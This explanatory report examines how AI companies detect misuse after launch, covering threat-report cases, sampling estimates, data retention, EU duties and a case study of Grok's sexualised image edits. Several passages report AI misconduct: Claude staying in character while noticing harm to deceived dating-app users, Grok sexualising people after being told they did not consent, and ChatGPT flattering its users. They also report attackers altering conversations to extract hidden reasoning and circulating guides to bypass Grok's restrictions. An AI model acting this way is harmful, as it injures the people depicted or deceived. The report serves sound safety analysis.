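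These are disagreements between two automated judges, and the researchers treated the newer one as correct. The 31% also doesn't mean that the filters missed the other 69%, since some of those conversations may have been harmless. Claude may also have refused some of the requests.

A public collection of conversations such as WildChat could probably have shown Anthropic that its filters mistakenly reacted to CVs and fantasy games. But only Anthropic's own logs could have contained the keyword network, because it consisted of particular people abusing Anthropic's service.

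Computer use is a good test of how much monitoring adds to prediction. Before launching the feature in October 2024, Anthropic concluded that it could help spammers, so it prepared new detection methods and a way to disable the tool for suspicious accounts. It also prepared filters for expected abuses, such as creating social media accounts. Apart from the work of known red-teamers, the most harmful behaviour Sumers and colleagues then observed was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, so the prediction was largely right. The monitoring also flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which nobody had listed in its instructions. But Anthropic could have listed them, because people were already buying such things online before Claude could do so.

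### Seventy fake newsrooms

Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports that show what such investigations look like now. The companies choose which cases to include, usually for their novelty or seriousness, so the reports provide little evidence of how common each kind of abuse is.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an account that supplied content to about 70 websites posing as local newspapers. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and about 250 fake accounts on the social network X commented on the articles. Much of Claude's work was rewriting real news stories with a political slant, sometimes in opposite directions for different audiences. Someone who read only one of these requests might have thought it came from a partisan editor.

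The clearest signal appeared outside Claude, when the websites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another on 11 September 2025. Real newspapers also run the same agency story at about the same time, so this alone would have been weak evidence. But the sites shared their hosting, which let investigators connect them to one Claude account and a French advertising agency. Anthropic banned the account, built new detection methods based on the network's behaviour and published identifying details for other companies to use.

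OpenAI made similar connections in June 2026, when it banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that were probably Chinese. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) explains that the X accounts posting one group's cartoons and comments seemed to belong to a wider network. Other accounts in that network had spread false claims of a ChatGPT data breach. They repeatedly amplified the accounts posting the cartoons, and once both sets quoted the same stranger's post within a few hours. None of the posts about the breach appeared to come from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI would not have found that part of the operation from ChatGPT's logs alone. It reported no new safeguard beyond the bans, although it said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that each operation it disrupts helps it refine its defences.

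The first sign of abuse can also come from outside the company. Anthropic began investigating a Russian operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from researchers who follow the Wagner mercenary group, then built automated detection from what it learned. In cases like this, observing real use still matters, but the company's own records may be only a small part of the evidence.

### Dating apps with invented people

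Another case in the September report concerns a Chinese studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. During two weeks in April 2026, the studio used Claude to write about 2.36 million messages under more than 4,700 invented identities to at least 25,000 people. These people paid to keep talking and believed that everyone on the apps was human. The studio mixed in some real people to make the apps convincing.

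The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no exchange showed that the users were being deceived or charged. In a few cases, including when a user mentioned a serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

Anthropic doesn't say what signal led it to the studio. It says most of the accounts belonged to networks reselling access to Claude, which its general detection of account abuse often catches. It banned the accounts and shared its findings with Apple, Google and other AI companies, but reported no new safeguard against this kind of deception. A company can write a rule against passing off a chatbot as a person before it has any users. To check whether an app obeys the rule, the company has to look at the app itself, because the conversation can read the same whether or not the app is deceiving its users.

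### Industrial copying

The distillation campaigns led to more new safeguards. Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their combination of enormous total volume, highly repetitive prompts and a narrow focus on skills valuable for training, such as coding. It used network addresses and other technical records to work out who was responsible, and in some cases other companies corroborated its findings. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running.

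TechInformed reported that the three companies had not responded to requests for comment when Anthropic published these accusations in February 2026. Outsiders can't check the attribution, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying its models. The purpose of the traffic is more open to interpretation than its scale.

By summer the numbers were much larger. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. By then it had strengthened its classifiers for this kind of extraction and could require suspicious accounts to prove their identity. It had also made Claude show a summary of its reasoning, which is less useful for training another model than the full text. With Fable 5.1, it stopped new API accounts from altering earlier parts of a conversation, because attackers had done this to get Claude to reveal its reasoning.

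Only some of these safeguards had to wait for an attack. AI companies distil their own models, so they know what distillation traffic looks like and could generate it to test a detector. OpenAI had already hidden the full reasoning of its o1 model in September 2024, partly for competitive reasons. The restriction on altering conversations is a better example of learning from use, though a red-teamer paid to extract the reasoning might have found the same weakness.

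### Offenders who adapt

Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, and the traffic soon moved to a second pool of accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Researchers who study spam and fraud would have expected this. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer changes messages to get past the filter, and the filter's designer tries to anticipate the changes. Kurt Thomas and colleagues later bought fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months and used what they learned to identify several million more, most of which Twitter disabled. For a while, nearly all newly bought accounts didn't work, but the merchants partly recovered within weeks.

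This research also suggests that a detector based on payments or infrastructure may stay useful for longer than one based on wording, because rewording a message is easier than finding a new way to take payment. In 2011 Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced the businesses behind spam for medicines, counterfeit goods and software. They found that a handful of banks handled payments for 95% of the products.

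Coordination is also hard to hide completely, because the accounts have to do the same job. In 2014, Qiang Cao and colleagues described SynchroTrap, which looked for groups of accounts that repeatedly took similar actions at about the same time. It uncovered more than two million malicious accounts in one month at Facebook and Instagram. An AI company could have adopted the idea before it had any customers, but it would still have had to learn from its own traffic how often legitimate accounts act together, as when a class of students all start the same assignment at the same time.

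Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over one year, and found that the users' habits changed gradually. Between the first and second halves of the year, they used Claude somewhat less to develop malware and write phishing messages, and more to work inside networks they had already entered. The most common techniques stayed much the same.

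The study also found that using Claude to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network was a much better sign that an account would score as most dangerous than technical skill or the number of techniques used. Security analysts often judge attackers by those last two measures, but neither predicted the scores well. Anthropic expanded its classifiers and probes accordingly. The result depends on Anthropic's own risk score, and the study covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in detail. People who escaped detection may behave differently.

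### Counting the abuse that detectors miss

The number of accounts a company bans is a poor measure of abuse, because it also rises when detectors improve. Online platforms instead estimate how common abuse is by having people review a sample of cases. They oversample suspicious cases and then correct the estimate for this.

Suppose a chatbot has a million accounts, and its detectors flag 10,000 as suspicious. Reviewers examine 500 of the flagged accounts and find that 200 (40%) are abusive, which suggests about 4,000 abusive accounts in the flagged group. They also examine 500 of the remaining 990,000 and find one abusive account, which suggests about 1,980 more. The estimated total is nearly 6,000 abusive accounts, or about 0.6% of all accounts.

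The estimate depends heavily on that single account. If the reviewers had happened to find none in the second group, it would have been 4,000, and with two it would have been nearly 8,000. A company therefore knows much less about the abuse its detectors miss than about the abuse they catch, and it has to review many more unsuspicious accounts to learn more.

Coordinated abuse is harder for platforms to count than violent images. A reviewer can recognise a violent image on its own, but a single account asking for search keywords looks innocent. The reviewer also needs to see which other accounts made the same requests, paid with the same card or were active at the same times. Without that information, even a large, perfectly random sample will produce an estimate that is too low.

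### What can be ready on launch day

A company can prepare most of the machinery of monitoring before it has users.

| Part of the system | Before launch | What real use adds |
|---|---|---|
| Logs, access rules and deletion dates | Can be complete | Whether the records last long enough to reveal slow abuse |
| Identity checks, payment checks and rate limits | Can copy those used against fraud elsewhere | How many honest customers they obstruct |
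| Software that summarises and groups conversations | Can be tested on synthetic chats or an older product | Groups that nobody expected |
| Review queues and trained reviewers | Can be ready | How many reviewers the company needs |
| The product's normal patterns | A guess based on similar products | The actual patterns |
| Offenders' current habits | Partly known from other companies and public forums | Who is abusing this product, and how |

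To set a good rate limit, a company needs to know how customers normally use its model. Before launch, it can easily limit each account to 1,000 requests a day, but it doesn't know whether that will stop a spammer or a customer whose coding agent sends a request every few seconds. It can start with a cautious limit and raise it, as OpenAI did with access to GPT-3, but some customers will be blocked before the limit is raised.

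Traffic from other products is an imperfect guide to normal use. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's traffic with two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS, and found that coding was common in all three. But WildChat had many requests for image-generator prompts, and LMSYS had more people testing what the models could do. A detector that used WildChat as its baseline might treat a sudden wave of image prompts as ordinary on a service where it would be very strange.

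Staff use and small trials can teach a company some of what it needs to know before release, and information from other companies can help it learn offenders' habits. Anthropic shares technical details of distillation campaigns with other AI companies and cloud providers, so a new company could start with detectors for methods that others have already seen. But even with access to every company's records, an investigator couldn't identify a network that hadn't yet opened its accounts, so that work has to wait until the product is in use.

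### The privacy objection

A company has to store conversations to compare them, and they may contain medical histories, legal advice or trade secrets. These records can leak, and employees can misuse them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that some users may find a system like Clio invasive whatever protections it has.

When used for general research, Clio protects privacy by leaving private details out of its descriptions, discarding groups with too few people, and having a model check the final summaries. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information reached the final results. But Tamkin and colleagues couldn't offer a mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from summaries of this kind.

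These protections also don't resolve the objection to monitoring for abuse. Anthropic needs to know which account is responsible to ban a spammer, so for safety work it links the results to accounts and keeps small groups. For these results, it relies on restricting access to a few authorised staff.

Investigations can also expose people who never chose to use the service. Anthropic says that DeepSeek and Moonshot forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude, apparently without telling them. The requests it found included company documents, passwords and surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu whom the authorities seemed to be tracking.

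The dispute intensified in June 2026, when Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 and similar models. Many business customers had previously had zero data retention, meaning Anthropic discarded their requests and answers after processing them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. Only approved reviewers can read the retained data, usually after an automated system has flagged something, and a permanent log records each access.

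Banks, hospitals and law firms often have legal duties that make it hard to let another company store their data. In August OpenAI previewed a system for them called Private Safety Processing, which it planned to start introducing in September. The system looks for misuse across related conversations and sends OpenAI only a narrow warning signal. The records stay on the customer's own systems, or on OpenAI's, encrypted so that only the customer can decrypt them.

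Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar arrangement on 1 September, to be introduced in phases from the autumn. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the records in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or biological weapons, or stolen login details. They send any warning to the customer, whose staff investigate, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations.

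This answers much of the privacy objection well. It also works very well against some kinds of abuse. For example, a bank wants to know if its login details have been stolen, and its security team can tell better than Anthropic whether a strange request came from an employee. But the customer now has to provide staff to review the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

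The arrangement works less well when the customer is the one committing the abuse, because the warning goes to the offender. Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing carefully who is eligible. An attack spread across several customers would also be harder to piece together, because the records are in separate places. Anthropic may also learn less from each case. If the customer's staff decide a warning was a false alarm and don't tell Anthropic, the classifier will probably make the same mistake again.

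### Where the developer can't look

Some customers still have zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that its existing safety systems for these customers evaluate each interaction separately. According to Anthropic's privacy guidance, the company keeps the results of its safety classifiers even under zero retention. It can therefore notice an account that repeatedly triggers a filter, but it can't go back and connect many requests that each looked harmless.

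In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic called the 30-day rule "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks". Within weeks, it was exempting eligible customers until the new system was ready. Attackers can still steal these customers' login details, even if Anthropic considers the customers themselves unlikely to abuse the models. The company had also said it could lose business because of the rule, especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one.

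The developer of a downloadable model usually has no records of how people use it. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that someone linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused. OpenAI learned more only because the same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help and that the wider effort relied on AI models running on the operators' own computers.

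Detecting such operations requires looking where their results appear, such as on social networks, app stores and bank payments. Methods like SynchroTrap can still work there, because they depend on what accounts do, not on which model wrote their posts. Companies that host downloadable models can also monitor their own customers, but nobody can monitor a copy on a private computer this way.

### Duties to monitor in EU law

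In the European Union, watching for harm after release is partly a legal duty. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks that arise from how people use them. Developers must also track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

Anthropic and OpenAI have signed a code of practice that sets out ways to comply. Its suggestions for monitoring include collecting user reports, watching public forums and software repositories, and developing privacy-protecting ways to analyse logs. The code focuses on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and harmful manipulation of people. A large influence operation could fall within its scope, but ordinary search-engine spam probably wouldn't.

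The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those that help employers choose whom to hire. Providers must collect and analyse data on how these systems perform throughout their lifetime. They must have a written plan for this monitoring before they put a system on the market, although the monitoring can produce findings only afterwards. Most of these rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

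EU data protection law limits this monitoring because a company must not keep personal data for longer than it needs. The company therefore has to justify a retention period, such as 30 days, by the kinds of abuse it expects to find, and it will know more about those once people are using the product.

Developers of downloadable models have to report serious incidents too if their models are capable enough to fall under the rules. Without logs, they depend largely on public forums, user reports and whatever the companies hosting their models will share.

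## Grok's sexualised images, 2025–2026: a harm that was known in advance

At the end of 2025, users of the social media platform X found that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress women in photographs on request. A company launching an image editor could know in advance that some people would try this, because people had been using AI for it since at least 2019. By contrast, a company can't identify a network of scammers before the network has opened its accounts.

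Grok has a public account on X, which xAI owned. In late December X added a feature that let people use Grok to edit any image on the platform without the poster's permission. Users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results publicly.

### How many images

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report for The New York Times that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

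To estimate how many were sexual, the reporters analysed 525,000 images from the first week of January. They used Grounding DINO, a public model that finds objects in pictures, to pick out images of women, and OpenAI's moderation service to judge which images were sexual. They then checked a selection by eye. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women.

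The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023, classed 12,995 (65%) of a random sample of 20,000 Grok images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Grok made about 4.6 million images in the 11 days the group studied, which gives a total of about 3 million sexualised images. The sample included 101 sexualised images that probably showed children, which gives a total of about 23,000. Sampling error alone could put the true number anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and guessing ages from pictures adds more uncertainty.

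Using a slightly different measure, the research group AI Forensics found in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) that 53% of more than 20,000 images showed people in "minimal attire". Google's Gemini model classified people in 2% of the images as appearing 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing.

The three estimates differ partly because they used different definitions. The Times counted only women, while the Center for Countering Digital Hate counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. None measured consent, so a man who asked for a picture of himself in a bikini could count towards the 3 million. The number of people Grok harmed is therefore unknown, though clearly very large.

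### Restrictions in stages

X first warned users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to a spokesperson quoted by TechSpot. On 8 January, X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which substantially reduced the number of images.

On 14 January X said it had blocked everyone, including paying users, from using Grok's account to edit images of real people into revealing clothing. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reports that X also stopped users from generating images of real people in underwear or swimwear in places where this is illegal. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether.

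The new rules left large gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where journalists could still make realistic nude images of real people on 15 January, according to a Futurism timeline. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the 20,000-image sample were still on X that day.

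In mid and late January, after X had announced these restrictions, nine reporters tested Grok for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Grok still sexualised people after the reporters had told it those people did not consent. ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot declined similar requests, according to Devdiscourse's *Controversy Over Elon Musk's Grok* (2026). In June, Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) notes that guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating openly.

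### What people knew beforehand

In 2019 a programmer released DeepNude, an app that turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes, and withdrew it a few days later, after a public outcry. Many imitators followed. By 2023 one forum for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. In January 2024 fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread so widely on X that the platform temporarily blocked searches for her name.

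Other developers had already acted on this risk. When OpenAI released the image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022, it didn't let users upload photographs of realistic faces. It lifted the ban that September after improving its filters. Anthropic likewise started with a broad block on biology questions on Fable 5 and narrowed it later.

In April 2024 ten companies signed the Safety by Design commitments, which the child protection charity Thorn wrote with the nonprofit All Tech Is Human. The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. They promised to keep child sexual abuse material out of their training data, test whether their models could produce it, and release models only after evaluating them for child safety. Neither xAI nor X was among the ten.

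xAI had the most important rules in writing anyway. In a version dated January 2025, xAI's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids users to sexualise children or depict real people "in a pornographic manner". A bikini picture may not count as pornographic, so the rule about adults left some room for dispute. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy*, a later version, closes this gap by naming the undressing of real people. But nobody needed chat logs to write that sentence, since undressing women was the advertised purpose of apps that had existed for years.

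In the summer of 2025 xAI added a "spicy" mode to its image generator that removed protections against adult content, according to Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK*. The Verge soon reported that this mode had made topless videos of Taylor Swift for a tester who had not asked for nudity. Earlier, in May 2025, the news site 404 Media had reported that X users were replying to women's photos by asking Grok to remove the women's clothes, and that Grok was responding with pictures of them in underwear or bikinis.

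Musk said in January 2026 that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that people sometimes got unexpected results by hacking its prompts. New jailbreaks are hard to predict, but many of the requests were as plain as "put her in a bikini", and xAI could have tested those before releasing the feature.

### Which safeguards were in place

The table lists safeguards that xAI or X could have had ready before late December 2025.

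| Safeguard | Status |
|---|---|
| Rule against sexualising children and making pornographic likenesses | In xAI's policy by January 2025 |
| Block on editing real people into revealing clothing | X announced it on 14 January 2026 |
| Automated check of each image before Grok posts it | Absent or ineffective, given how many images Grok posted |
| Limits on who can edit images | Paying users only, from 8 January 2026 |
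| Assessment of Grok's risks in X's annual EU reports | None |
| Adequate safety staff | Two or three people for most of 2025 |

The last two rows come from *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle, a legal scholar, takes the staffing figure from press reports of internal documents and contrasts it with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. She believes xAI removed Grok's safeguards, or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. The missing safeguards are well documented, but xAI's motives are hard to establish from outside.

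An automated check would not have required new research. The Times sorted half a million of Grok's images with two existing models, one of them a descendant of the filter that OpenAI trained on GPT-3 traffic. xAI could have run similar software on each image before posting it. The software would have made mistakes, but probably far fewer than xAI made without an effective check.

### Consent and borderline images

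Usage data could still have helped set the threshold. A swimwear shop may want to show its own model in a different bikini, and someone may want a silly picture of himself. The software can't determine from a picture whether the person in it has agreed. The detection company Copyleaks traced the trend to adult performers who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves as advertising. Others then made the same request about women who had not agreed.

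Records of real requests would show how common legitimate uses are. Suppose a detector catches 95% of abusive edits and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. If 1% of a million edits are abusive, it blocks 9,500 abusive edits and 19,800 harmless ones, so about a third of its flags are correct. If half are abusive, as may have been the case in early January, 98% of its flags are correct. A developer that knows only the January figure would underestimate how often the detector blocks harmless edits in an ordinary month.

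This uncertainty is a poor reason to launch without a block. With a block, some people couldn't make joke pictures of themselves in bikinis, and shops could use other software. Someone whose classmates pass around a fake nude of her may suffer for years. Because that harm is so much greater, a developer should start by refusing sexualised edits of any real person. It can then study the refused requests, without generating any images, to find exceptions it can safely allow, such as edits requested by people who prove that the photograph is of them.

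Sexual images of children have no legitimate use that a safeguard would need to protect. The difficulty is telling a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old by sight. A developer can measure how often its system misjudges age by testing it on ordinary photographs of people whose ages are known, and can refuse requests whenever age is in doubt.

Real requests also revealed kinds of abuse that a rule about nudity would miss. The Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), which investigates online abuse, collected 1,625 abusive requests from 7 January. According to CIR's *Grok'd*, 72% concerned images of women, and 98% of those were sexual. Requests about men were less often sexual (66%), and more of them used racial or ethnic caricature, such as dressing a man as a "terrorist". Testers could have thought of some of these, but a sample of users' requests is a better guide to which humiliations people choose.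 Similarly, once users know that Grok refuses bikinis, they try other clothes, such as leotards, and the developer has to watch what they try next.

### Learning from other companies' incidents

xAI could have learned most of what it needed to know from earlier incidents involving other companies' products. A developer can search incident records, which are public descriptions of harm caused by AI systems, for cases involving products like its own. For each case, it can ask whether its product could do the same thing and which of its safeguards would prevent it. A 2025 search for incidents involving image generators would have turned up the DeepNude app, the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift and many cases of schoolboys making fake nudes of classmates.

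The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from the news. Its entry *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes about 3 million images as non-consensual. The figure seems to come from an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* reports that the Center had cautioned that it did not examine the original photos or determine consent. The OECD also labels its summary as AI-generated. A developer can rely on such an entry to learn that a harm exists but should check the numbers elsewhere.

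News reports also rarely explain why a safeguard failed. To apply the lesson in detail, other companies would need to know what xAI's filters checked, how they scored the images that got through and what its staff saw. Companies seldom publish this because it could help attackers or opponents in court. Outside researchers can fill some of the gap, but Marsh reports in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexual deepfakes. He says the deepfake problem goes much further than Grok.

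### Duties to assess risk before launch

Britain and the European Union legally require platforms like X to look for such risks in advance. Since March 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required them to assess the risk that users will encounter illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent. Ofcom (2026), the British regulator, says platforms must also update this assessment before making any significant change to their service. A tool that lets anyone alter anyone else's photographs looks like such a change.

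Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January 2026 into whether X had done this and had taken appropriate steps to protect users. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content in October, after X fixed separate faults in how it kept children from seeing pornography. Ofcom had still made no finding about Grok.

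The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce serious risks from their services, and to send the European Commission a report before introducing a feature that critically changes those risks. The Commission began examining on 26 January whether X had met these duties for Grok, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It had not decided by 3 December.

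X wrote three annual risk reports, but Vergnolle found that none mentioned Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough related that X had to include it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid the duty by assigning its riskiest feature to a sister company. Even if it agrees, the duty still relies on companies judging their own products honestly and on the Commission acting faster than it has so far.

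The laws also leave gaps. Katten's *Ofcom's investigations into AI platforms* explains that the British act doesn't cover a chatbot if it talks only to its own user, doesn't search several websites or databases and can't produce pornography. The EU's strictest duties apply only to services that about a tenth of its population uses each month. The Commission added ChatGPT to that group in August (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). But many deepfakes are on small sites. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 such websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament and found manipulated sexual images of eight, all women. Another 22 members appeared on pages that linked their names to undressing tools.

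An EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect in December 2026. Such a ban leaves a company less room to argue about whether it foresaw the risk. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule more than enforcement of the existing ones.

### The objection to learning on the public

Some people think a company has no right to learn about a danger by exposing the public to it. In the Grok case, they can argue that the people in the photographs never agreed to the risk, that xAI could have foreseen the harm, and that many of those harmed were not using Grok. Together these claims make a strong case, but they apply better to some products than to others.

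Putting people at risk without their consent isn't always wrong. Every new car does this to pedestrians, and few people think selling cars should be forbidden. We accept some risk from strangers when the activity is useful and they take reasonable precautions. Grok's users had at least accepted its terms, though most people don't read such terms and could hardly have learned from them how well the safeguards worked.

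Foreseeability matters more, because a company that can foresee a harm can usually act beforehand. xAI could easily have foreseen this one. GPT-5.1's use of its browser as a calculator was not foreseeable in the same way, though OpenAI could have discovered it in a simulation. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel has proposed treating new technologies as social experiments. One of his conditions for an acceptable experiment is that there is no other reasonable way to learn about the technology's risks. Grok's launch failed that condition, since a tester could have discovered the main danger in minutes.

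Grok can also hurt people who don't use it, which is a reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before releasing such a product. A schoolgirl whose selfie a stranger turns into a bikini picture gets nothing from Grok, can't opt out, and may not even know the picture exists. When ChatGPT flattered its users in April 2025, by contrast, most of the people at risk were using it themselves and could at least stop.

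A small release does less damage than a large one, as defenders of gradual release point out, and this was one of OpenAI's reasons for opening GPT-3 to a few developers first. But the number of users is a poor measure of how many people are at risk, because one person with an image editor can harm hundreds of others. If xAI had opened the feature to only 1% of users, and they had behaved like the rest, they would still have made about 18,000 sexualised images of women in nine days. A trial in which volunteers edited only photographs of themselves, and only they could see the results, would have tested the filter while exposing few people to harm.

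xAI had no excuse for missing a harm that other companies had already blocked, despite the other common reply that testing can't reveal every risk. Nobody could have predicted in November how far Musk's bikini picture would spread the trend, but that uncertainty was a reason to prepare for it to spread widely. The law also limits testing. In many countries it is a crime to make sexual images of children even to test a model, though in November 2025 the British government proposed letting authorised organisations run such tests. Until a developer has permission, it can test separately whether its model sexualises photographs of adult volunteers and whether its detector recognises children in ordinary clothes. If either test goes badly, the developer has reason to delay the launch.

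Grok was easier to use than other tools that could make fake nudes, and it posted its pictures on a platform with a huge audience, often where the woman pictured would see them. Many of its users had probably never looked for an undressing app, though people determined to make a fake nude could already do so without Grok.

A limited release protects people only if the company acts on what it learns. OpenAI began correcting its flattering model two days after the rollout finished. Users had been making Grok undress women on X since at least May 2025, initially on a smaller scale, but X did not restrict the feature until January 2026.
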